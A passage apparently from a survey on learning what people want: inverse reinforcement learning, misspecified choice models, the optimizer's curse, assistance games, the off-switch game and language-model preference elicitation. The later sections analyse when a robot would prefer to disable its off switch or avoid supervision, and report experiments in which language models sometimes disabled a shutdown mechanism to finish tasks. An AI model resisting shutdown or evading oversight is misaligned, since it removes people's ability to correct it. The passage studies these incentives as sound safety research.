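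Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) make a related argument in *Computational Rationalization* that a few goals can describe a whole strategy, which would take far more observations to learn directly. For instance, a driver's dislike of tolls and delays might explain her route between any two places in a city, but a table of her past routes would cover only the trips she had already made.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested how well four models carry over to new data. Each model had to predict the certainty equivalent of a lottery, which is the sure sum of money that a person considers equally good. Two of the models, expected utility and prospect theory, came from economics. Prospect theory adds distortions to expected utility, such as giving too much weight to small probabilities. The other two, a random forest and kernel regression,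 were flexible statistical methods with no theory of choice.

The flexible methods did slightly better for most groups when the training and test data came from the same group of people, but the economic models were more reliable when the data came from different groups. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve when fitted to the new group. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest, so both could come close to the lowest error, but the random forest's bad predictions were much worse.

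The reason seems to be that the lotteries changed, rather than the people. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had seen the same lotteries, all the models did about equally well. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so if it has seen only lotteries with prizes of up to £100, it can't predict that someone would value a new one at £500. An economic model has a formula that can still be applied to the larger prize, though it may be inaccurate there.

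This is good evidence for utilities when the options change, but it has limits. Centaur starts with a language model's general knowledge, which a random forest lacks, and it handled a third option much better than the specialised model did. A formula transfers well only if the quantities assumed to be fixed stay fixed. In the Las Vegas experiment with bets, for example, utilities inferred from people's choices would have wrongly predicted selling prices for most of those who chose the safe bet.

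Direct predictors also lose accuracy in unfamiliar settings. Göschel (2026), in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments well but overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. It did worse on field experiments, where people were going about their daily lives.

So a forecaster with plenty of data from similar situations probably doesn't need to infer utilities, while one who expects new prices or products has good reason to. A direct predictor can also be used to improve a simpler model. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule had a misfit score of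 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the misfit to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. If the average is over the products' scores, the new rule is an additive utility function that gives more weight to the better experts.

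## When a learned utility function misleads

A utility function can fit everything an agent has done and still lead to bad advice or a wrong forecast. One reason is that other utility functions may fit the same behaviour equally well. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited evidence of a given kind would single out one of them. Choices among the three cars can't single one out if the agent never makes a mistake. She picks A every time whether w is 0.65 or 0.95, so watching her for another year wouldn't show which value is right.

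### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave an agent's behaviour exactly as it was. These are the main ones:

| Change | Example | When it starts to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Doubling every reward | When someone averages over several possible reward functions |
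| Potential-based shaping | A bonus for reaching a place, which the agent repays on leaving | When the discount factor changes |
| Redistribution | Moving reward from one possible result of an action to another, with the same average | When the probabilities of the results change |
| Unvisited states | Any reward at all for a place the agent can't reach | When the agent can reach it |

Potential-based shaping is the least obvious of these. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

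R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ can be any function that gives each state a number, and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose a driver can go straight home for a reward of 1, or stop at a café for 0 and then go home for 1. If γ is 0.9, the café route is worth 0.9, so she goes straight home. If we add 90 for reaching the café and subtract 100 for leaving it, the café route is still worth 90 + 0.9 × (1 − 100) = 0.9. So we can't tell from her driving whether she is indifferent to the café or loves arriving and hates leaving.

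An agent who makes mistakes can reveal more about its utility function than one who doesn't. Under the noisily rational choice model with β = 5, the agent chooses A over B 82% of the time if w is 0.65 and 99% of the time if w is 0.95, so with enough choices an observer could work out w exactly. Skalse and colleagues found a similar result for comparisons between sequences of events. Perfectly accurate answers give only a ranking of the options, while noisy ones also show how far apart the options are. In both cases, the observer can learn this extra information only if they know exactly how the agent's mistakes arise.

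The ambiguity is mostly harmless for decisions in the same environment, because the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour usually share the same best policies there, so an adviser can use any of them. Skalse and colleagues note one exception, which is that error-free comparisons give only a ranking, and a ranking isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain results.

### When the environment changes

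Suppose a driver always takes a shortcut that is clear half the time and jammed half the time. She might value a clear road at 1 and a jam at 0. Her behaviour would be the same if she valued a clear road at 0 and a jam at 1, or a clear road at 5 and a jam at −4, because the shortcut's average value is 0.5 in each case. If a new junction keeps the shortcut clear nine times in ten, the shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.1 or 4.1, depending on which function is right.

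Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's results change, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards to depend on both the action and its result, as the driver's do. We can safely assume that she doesn't enjoy traffic jams, but that assumption doesn't come from watching her drive.

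This qualifies the case for inferring utilities to predict choices in new circumstances. The forecast about the soundproofed car worked because the observer assumed that utility was a weighted sum of speed and quiet. Without some such assumption, old choices may provide no information about the parts of a utility function that become relevant in a new situation. Waugh and colleagues face the same difficulty when several people act at once. To predict behaviour in a new game, they have to assume that preferences under which the players had little regret in the old game would also leave them with little regret in the new one.

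### Attitudes to risk

An agent's attitude to risk is easy to misjudge from a single environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an observer who knows the rewards, such as sums of money, and wants to learn the agent's utility function for the total reward. Suppose the agent takes £50 for sure over an even chance of £150 or nothing. If £150 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, then £50 has a utility of at least 0.5. If the chance of winning rises to 70%, the agent will gamble if that utility is 0.6 but still take the £50 if it is 0.8.

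Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can explain the same behaviour but share no best policy once the probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost ideal under one function can be clearly bad under the other, so an adviser who picks the wrong function may give poor advice there too.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows down which utility functions she could have. If she gambles at 70%, the utility of £50 is at most 0.7. Each new probability works like another standard gamble. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer who saw all the agent's best policies in every possible environment could identify her utility function exactly. Nobody will ever have that much evidence, but a few well-chosen environments may be enough for a particular decision.

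They also asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would act in a small five-step problem with money at stake. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that choices depend only on the current state, so they would misinterpret these answers. The sample is tiny, but it is easy to believe that someone with £1,000 would take a risk that they would refuse if they had nothing.

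### Preferences or irrationality

Observing an agent in more environments doesn't help if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns rewards into actions. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). An agent who always chooses A over B may prefer A and choose well, or may prefer B and always choose the one she likes less. If we reverse both the planner and the reward function, the behaviour stays the same in every environment.

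Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever policy an adviser adopts, some reward function fits the evidence and gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

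- The agent wants nothing and would act this way whatever the rewards were.
- The agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets a reward only for doing exactly what she does.
- The agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets a penalty only for doing exactly what she does.

Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function produces the agent's behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, and each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that description. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little code, just two minus signs. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation had the shortest code.

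Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include many details, such as that an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about in cases like the Allais paradox.

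The argument matters more for advice than for prediction. The original and reversed explanations lead to the same forecasts in every environment, but an adviser who believed the reversed one would recommend the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They point out that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. The noisily rational choice model assumes that β is positive, which rules out an agent who always does the opposite of what she wants. But it treats systematic mistakes as random.

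An observer can sensibly use other evidence too, such as what the agent says she wants or whether she complains about the car afterwards. But speech is also behaviour, so it helps only if we assume that people mostly tell the truth and know what they want.

Another reply is that an adviser needs only the facts that affect the decision. This resolves the ambiguity from rescaling and potential-based shaping, but the adviser still needs to know whether the agent likes or dislikes A. Being sure of even one preference can help settle that. If we are sure that a woman would rather have a healthy baby than a miscarriage, we can reject the explanation that reverses all her preferences. Reversing only her preferences about tests would require a planner that works properly for some choices and backwards for others, which takes a longer program.

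Observation alone can't separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality, but in familiar situations, observation combined with fairly uncontroversial assumptions can. The problem is harder where people disagree about what a mistake is, or where the agent is unlike anyone we know.

### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least a little inaccurate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much this inaccuracy distorts the inferred reward function, and reports one discouraging result and one reassuring one.

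When actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a small error in the assumed choice probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. For any set of observed actions, one can construct an agent whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the assumed ones, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the agent's probabilities at exactly the observed actions. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the assumed probabilities in this pattern.

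The reassuring answer is that a more regular agent limits the error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

The error is in the reward function's parameters. D measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c is larger when choices are more informative. The main condition is roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Improving the choice model then lowers the limit on the error proportionally.

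Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. They also used demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every test, a more accurate choice model gave a more accurate reward function. But in the test with people, the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of a program that imitated the players. In practice, researchers don't have a correct model to mix in, and may improve theirs in one respect while leaving another badly wrong.

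*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a simulated person looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the person considered both concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

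An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose an agent with w = 0.9 chooses car C because A has sold out. An observer who thinks A was available will conclude that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and will recommend C again when A is back in stock, which gives the agent 0.3 less utility than A would. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that, in the worst case, this kind of error moves the observer's beliefs towards the opposite of the true reward function.

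Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the probabilities of an action's results, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function. In the example of the driver and the café, going straight home is best under both reward functions when the discount factor is 0.9. At 0.89, it is still best under the original function, but under the one with the café bonus, the café route is worth 90 − 0.89 × 99 = 1.89, so she should stop there. Even if the two discount factors were closer together, a bigger bonus would have the same effect.

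The two papers disagree mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that the evidence identifies a single reward function, while Skalse and Abate consider every reward function that fits, including ones with enormous bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such functions in advance might avoid some of the problem. Hong and colleagues' more optimistic result seems the better guide for an observer who is estimating a few sensible quantities. A flexible program that can represent almost any reward function could still learn one with these enormous bonuses.

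Being wrong about how often the agent errs can matter less. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed that under the noisily rational model, a wrong value of β does not change how the inferred reward function ranks policies, because it only scales all the rewards up or down. This holds only if the observer is free to rescale the rewards, and in the car example the scale is already fixed. If w is 0.7 and β is 5, the agent chooses A over B 88% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is 20 will infer that w is only 0.55 and recommend C, which gives the agent 0.1 less utility than its best option.

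### How errors in utilities become losses

An adviser usually cares less about the error in a utility function than about the regret it causes. A simple bound connects them. Suppose the adviser knows the utility of every option to within ε, and chooses the option x̂ with the highest estimate. If u is the true utility function, û is the estimate and x* is the best option, then

u(x̂) ≥ û(x̂) − ε ≥ û(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

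The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because the adviser chose x̂ for having the highest estimate. So the agent loses at most 2ε. The loss can be that large. If two options are worth 0.7 and 0.5, and the adviser estimates both at 0.6, each error is 0.1, but an agent who takes the worse option loses 0.2.

The bound also covers actions with uncertain results. If the adviser knows the probabilities and knows every outcome's utility to within ε, then its estimate of each action's expected utility is accurate to within ε, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them. If one action's estimate exceeds all the others by more than 2ε, that action is certainly the best, and an observer can predict that an agent who never errs will choose it.

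An adviser can cause a large loss even when the average error in its utility estimates is small. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and the adviser estimates every utility correctly except one, which it puts at 1 when the true value is 0. The average error is 0.001. If the best of the other options is worth 0.9, the adviser recommends the overrated option and the agent loses 0.9. In general, the loss can be as large as the average error multiplied by the number of options.

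Overrated options are a particular danger when a program learns from examples, because its training usually keeps the average error low only on examples like those it has seen. If an option makes up a millionth of the training data, overrating it by 1 adds only a millionth to the average error. But anyone who searches for the option with the highest estimate is likely to find it. Testing the program on more examples of the same kind would probably miss the problem, since the option is just as rare in the test.

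The way we measure error also matters. A reward function multiplied by 0.001 is almost equal to the same function multiplied by -0.001, but the two recommend opposite policies. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that removes differences due to potential-based shaping and redistribution, then rescales both functions to the same size before comparing them. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance. But calculating the distance requires the true reward function, so an adviser can use it to test a method on known examples but can't use it to measure their error with a new client.

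### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest estimate also favours options that the adviser has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. With 1,000 such options, it averages about 3.2.

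In this example the agent may be disappointed, but it has no reason to regret its choice, because every option is equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but still found that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart.

The curse leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose options of a certain kind have an average utility of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The adviser estimates option P at 0.8, with a typical error of 0.2, and option Q at 0.65, with a typical error of 0.05. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the adviser should move each estimate towards 0.5, keeping only the fraction

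0.1² / (0.1² + error²)

of its distance from 0.5. That fraction is 0.2 for P and 0.8 for Q. The corrected estimates are therefore 0.56 for P and 0.62 for Q, so Q is the better choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian correction, and according to a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a similar paper recommended it a year later. An adviser who averages over a posterior distribution has already made the correction, provided the prior and the choice model are accurate, unlike one who picks a single utility function that fits the evidence and treats it as the truth.

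### Attributes left out

The most damaging error may be to leave out something the agent cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the machine could trade some of it for more of something in the objective.

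One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the machine ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is worse than starting with 4 of all four, but better than starting with 3. The incomplete objective may therefore help at first and do harm only when the machine optimizes it further.

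Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for each level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. The second condition fails if, for example, the person values the sum of two attributes and can always trade one unit of the first for one unit of the second. The machine can then lower the second attribute without limit while raising the first by the same amount, which leaves the person's total unchanged.

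Omissions therefore matter more when an adviser has more freedom. A buyer choosing among three finished cars may do well enough if the adviser forgets to ask about safety, since all three have passed the same crash tests. A manufacturer who designs a new car only for speed and quiet has a reason to cut every safety feature that adds weight or cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person revise the objective at regular intervals, as neglected attributes start to decline. This works only if the machine continues to accept corrections.

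## Acting while still learning what someone wants

Most of the methods so far separate learning from acting. An adviser asks questions or studies past choices, and then makes a recommendation. But an assistant that shares a kitchen or a computer with someone can start on the parts of a job it is sure about, ask a question halfway through, watch what the person does, or wait.

### The assistance game

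The standard model of this situation comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment, and at each step both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot has only a prior over its possible values and never sees the reward, so it has to learn about θ from what the person does.

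In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a reward, so the robot aims for the person to get what they want. If it watches someone drink coffee every morning, it learns to bring them coffee. A robot that copied the person's reward function would instead want coffee for itself.

It also gives the person a reason to teach. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The robot's options are therefore worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50, much like the three cars.

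Suppose θ is 0.51. If the person ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is better when 1 + 50 is more than 2θ + 90θ, which means θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, θ must also be above 41/92, or about 0.446.

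*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should infer from an action therefore depends on the person's whole strategy. Two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5 if she is ignoring the robot, but above 0.554 if she is teaching it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow an agreed strategy, but teaching can help even when the robot doesn't expect it. They simulated people steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Although the robot assumed the person was collecting rewards roughly optimally, it did better afterwards if the person had shown it several rewarding places instead of going straight to the best one.

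Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP, the model Boutilier used to plan sequences of questions, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its distribution over θ.

### Acting before the answer arrives

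Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, compared two designs for an assistant on the TalkRL podcast. In one, a first module works out what the person wants, then a second module acts on the result. In the other, a single assistant plans its learning and its actions together. Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry.

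Suppose the three fillings are equally likely. The right pie is worth 1 on time and 0.8 an hour late, and the wrong pie is worth 0.4.

1. If the robot guesses the filling and bakes the pie now, the result is worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6 on average.
2. If it waits for Alice, asks her and then starts work, the pie is late, so the result is worth 0.8.
3. If it makes the crust now, asks Alice when she gets home and then adds the filling, the right pie is ready on time, worth 1.

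All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make it before it knows which pie Alice wants. It should wait to add the filling, which is hard to take out again. A robot designed to finish learning before it acts can't produce this plan.

Keeping options open is worth as much as the information that will arrive later. Suppose an assistant could order one of the three cars today, but can't reach the buyer until tomorrow. Ordering C today gives an expected utility of 0.6, while waiting to ask "A or B?" gives 0.75, so it should wait if a day's delay lowers expected utility by less than 0.15. If the dealer allows free exchanges, the assistant can order C today and swap it tomorrow after asking.

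Uncertainty about what someone wants matters most when a mistake is permanent. Most guarantees for programs that learn by trial and error assume that the program can recover from any mistake. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) drops this assumption and lets the program ask for help. It proves that, in its setting, any method that avoids catastrophe also earns high reward, with an average loss per step that shrinks towards zero.

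An assistant that plans ahead can also tell which questions to skip. Shah imagines a new household robot that asks its owner what time they like dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would hide if Martians invaded. Only the first answer is likely to affect what the robot does, and it can delay asking the last question until an invasion seems likely.

Sometimes the robot doesn't need to ask. If its owner starts gathering ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl without first watching them bake a whole pie. Shah notes that these results describe an ideal assistant and don't settle how to build one.

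### What a veto is worth

Suppose an assistant is considering selling some of a person's shares but isn't sure she wants it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models this kind of decision. The robot can carry out its plan at once, do nothing, or let the person choose between allowing the plan and switching the robot off. The plan is worth U to her, and doing nothing is worth 0.

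If the robot decides alone, it should act when the average of U is positive, so the expected result is max(E[U], 0). If the person decides and knows U, she allows the plan only when U is positive, and the expected result is E[max(U, 0)]. Letting her decide is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of her information about U. Like the EVOI of a question, it is never negative.

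Suppose the plan's utility to the person, U, is equally likely to be +2 or −1. A robot deciding alone would go ahead, because the expected gain is 0.5. If the robot let the person decide, she would allow the plan only when U was +2, which would raise the expected gain to 1. Her veto adds 0.5, so a robot that cares only about her utility has a reason to leave the off switch working.

The veto is worth 0 if the robot is certain that U is 2 (2 − 2 = 0) or certain that U is −1 (0 − 0 = 0). More generally, it is worth 0 whenever the robot is sure whether the plan is good or bad, even if it doesn't know by how much.

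The calculation also changes if the person makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, letting her decide is worth

½ × 2(1 − e) + ½ × (−1)e − 0.5 = 0.5 − 1.5e.

This value reaches zero when she is wrong a third of the time, and falls to −0.1 when she is wrong 40% of the time. It can be negative because a veto is binding, unlike the answer to a question. If the robot could treat "stop" as advice from someone who is wrong 40% of the time, it would estimate U at 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 and go ahead anyway. Because it can't, a robot that maximises expected utility would prefer to disable the switch at that error rate.

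Benavoli and colleagues prove similar results for a robot that has learned about the person's utilities from her earlier choices. Here, deferring means letting her decide.

| | Robot certain of her utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

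In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept even an approximate probability distribution sometimes did. This is a good argument against training an assistant on point estimates alone, at least if people are to keep control of it.

The kind of mistakes people make also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models an irrational person as one who always picks the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their own model, mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value, and many mistakes therefore do little harm.

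### When deferring stops paying

An assistant has less reason to defer as it learns more. Suppose its estimate of U is 0.5, with normally distributed error, and the person never makes mistakes.

| Standard deviation of the error | Value of her veto |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 |

If interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.01, the assistant should stop asking somewhere between the second and third rows. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any such penalty, a robot that is certain will always avoid supervision, even if the person never errs. They suggest that someone who wants to keep supervising should not penalise messages. But removing the penalty doesn't help if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because a robot that is certain would still do better by acting alone.

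Someone might reply that a good assistant should behave this way, since people don't want to confirm every morning that they take milk in their coffee. In the third row, acting without asking loses only 0.002 on average, which seems acceptable if it spares the person unwanted questions.

That reply assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate. Suppose U is −1 half the time, but the robot's prior gives this a probability of 1%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone is worth 1.97 and deferring 1.78, so it acts. In fact, acting alone is worth 0.5 on average and deferring 0.85. The robot can't detect the problem by checking its calculation, because the calculation is correct given its prior.

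Leaving out the person's true utility function altogether is worse. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, so if every utility function the robot considers makes the plan worthwhile, no protest can convince it otherwise, and it has to treat each attempt to stop it as a mistake. If it is also learning how often the person makes mistakes, her protests make her look less reliable and give it even less reason to defer. Ryan Carey and Smitha Milli, among others, have raised objections of this kind.

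An assistant could use a broad prior that gives some probability to unusual values, though nobody can list everything a person might care about. It could also check whether any of its candidate utility functions explains the person's behaviour well, and hand over control if none does. Both precautions seem worthwhile, but neither makes the assistant's incentive to defer reliable enough to replace an off switch that works whatever the assistant believes.

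The off-switch argument also assumes that the person knows U. She may know what she values but not what the plan would do. Suppose she refuses to sell her shares because she thinks the company is sound, but the robot has seen accounts that suggest otherwise. Her veto then reflects her beliefs about the company more than her values. Benavoli and colleagues accept that the guarantee can fail when the person and the robot hold different beliefs about the world.

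She may also be unsure what she values. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning how much she likes the options she repeatedly chooses between. Methods that treat her choices as close to optimal can fail while she is learning. A driver who has never tried car A may keep choosing car C, and an assistant that takes this as a settled preference might never suggest that she test-drive A.

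### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argued in December 2025 that uncertainty about a single utility function isn't enough for safety, because a person may have several utility functions that conflict. Forcing her to choose between options she can't rank makes her look error-prone, which weakens the robot's reason to defer to her.

One proposal is to let the person say that two options are incomparable, and to give the robot a separate utility function for each of her concerns. Suppose a plan is worth +2 for her finances and −1 for her family life. These are the same numbers as before, but now both apply at once. A robot that averaged them would get 0.5 and go ahead. A robot that keeps them separate finds that neither acting nor doing nothing is better for both concerns.

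With this change, Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other action beats deferring to a rational person on every count. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, since going ahead with the plan might not be beaten on every count either. They also add a rule that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, and much of their argument depends on that rule.

Their other proposal concerns orders to shut down. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Suppose each task is worth at most 1, and a robot gets a bonus of 5 for obeying an order to shut down. It obeys when three tasks are left, but when ten are left, each worth 1, it gains more by disobeying. Any finite bonus fails if the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus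 1 equals infinity plus 0.2, so the robot could no longer tell a good task from a poor one.

The proposed solution is a lexicographic utility function, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown order, and considers the value of the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because they violate the principle that enough of a small good outweighs a larger one.

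The top level has to depend on whether the person has ordered a shutdown. A robot that always preferred to stay on would resist being switched off, and one that always preferred to be off would try to get someone to switch it off. If the training data doesn't record these orders, the robot will learn whichever preference was more common in the data. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the top level by hand and learning only the value of the tasks.

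Strict priorities are awkward when results are uncertain. If a robot strictly puts obedience before useful work, a standard gamble can't compare the two, because the robot wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of disobeying, however much work it could do in return. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive to a café, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is easier, because the order is clear and people can prepare for what follows, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

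This solves only part of the problem. Many ordinary actions might slightly change the chance that the switch will work later. If the top level counts those chances, the robot should give up any amount of useful work to make a failure even slightly less likely. If it ignores them, the robot might do things that make the switch less reliable. A practical design would probably need to ignore risks below some threshold, which would bring back some of the trade-offs that strict priorities were meant to rule out.

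### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had studied assistance games only in very small settings, where the robot typically had to distinguish about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead used a building task modelled on the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told what it is. This task has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so no program could keep a separate probability for each one.

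A program for a game this large needs an accurate model of how people behave, and it has to plan while the goal is still very uncertain. AssistanceZero builds on AlphaZero, which learned to play board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will be rewarded. The assistant did better than ones trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and people needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help.

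This is progress on the practical objection that assistance games are too hard to solve, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. A misplaced block is easy to remove, and the assistant has little to gain by resisting correction, so the task doesn't test whether the assistant would still have an incentive to defer if its prior were wrong.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning methods for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. The paper measures performance by "assistance regret", how far the pair's total utility falls short of what the best joint strategy would have achieved in hindsight. This regret includes losses from poor coordination as well as from the assistant's ignorance, so a person who acts in a confusing way can raise it.

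Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will also improve the training of language models. Chatbots usually learn from people's ratings of their answers, which can reward an answer for seeming good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the user actually wants, which *AssistanceZero* presents as a way to remove the incentive to deceive. But training a large neural network shapes its behaviour on the training examples without determining how it produces that behaviour. A network might ask sensible questions throughout training without tracking its uncertainty, and then fail to defer in an unfamiliar situation, where deferring would be most valuable.

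## Eliciting preferences with language models

The designers of the questioning programs described so far have to choose the attributes, list the options and write the questions in advance. The agent can usually reply only by choosing an option or giving a number. A language model can do much of this preparation during the conversation. Suppose the buyer in the car example says that she takes work calls on the motorway. A program that accepts only comparisons between A, B and C can't use this remark, but a language model can infer that she cares about quiet. If she adds that her father has bad knees, the model can ask about seat height, even if the designers never listed it as an attribute.

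A language model also starts with a kind of prior, learned from what many people have written about their wants rather than from a database of earlier patients like the one the prenatal testing program needed. This prior is hard to inspect and can be crude. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

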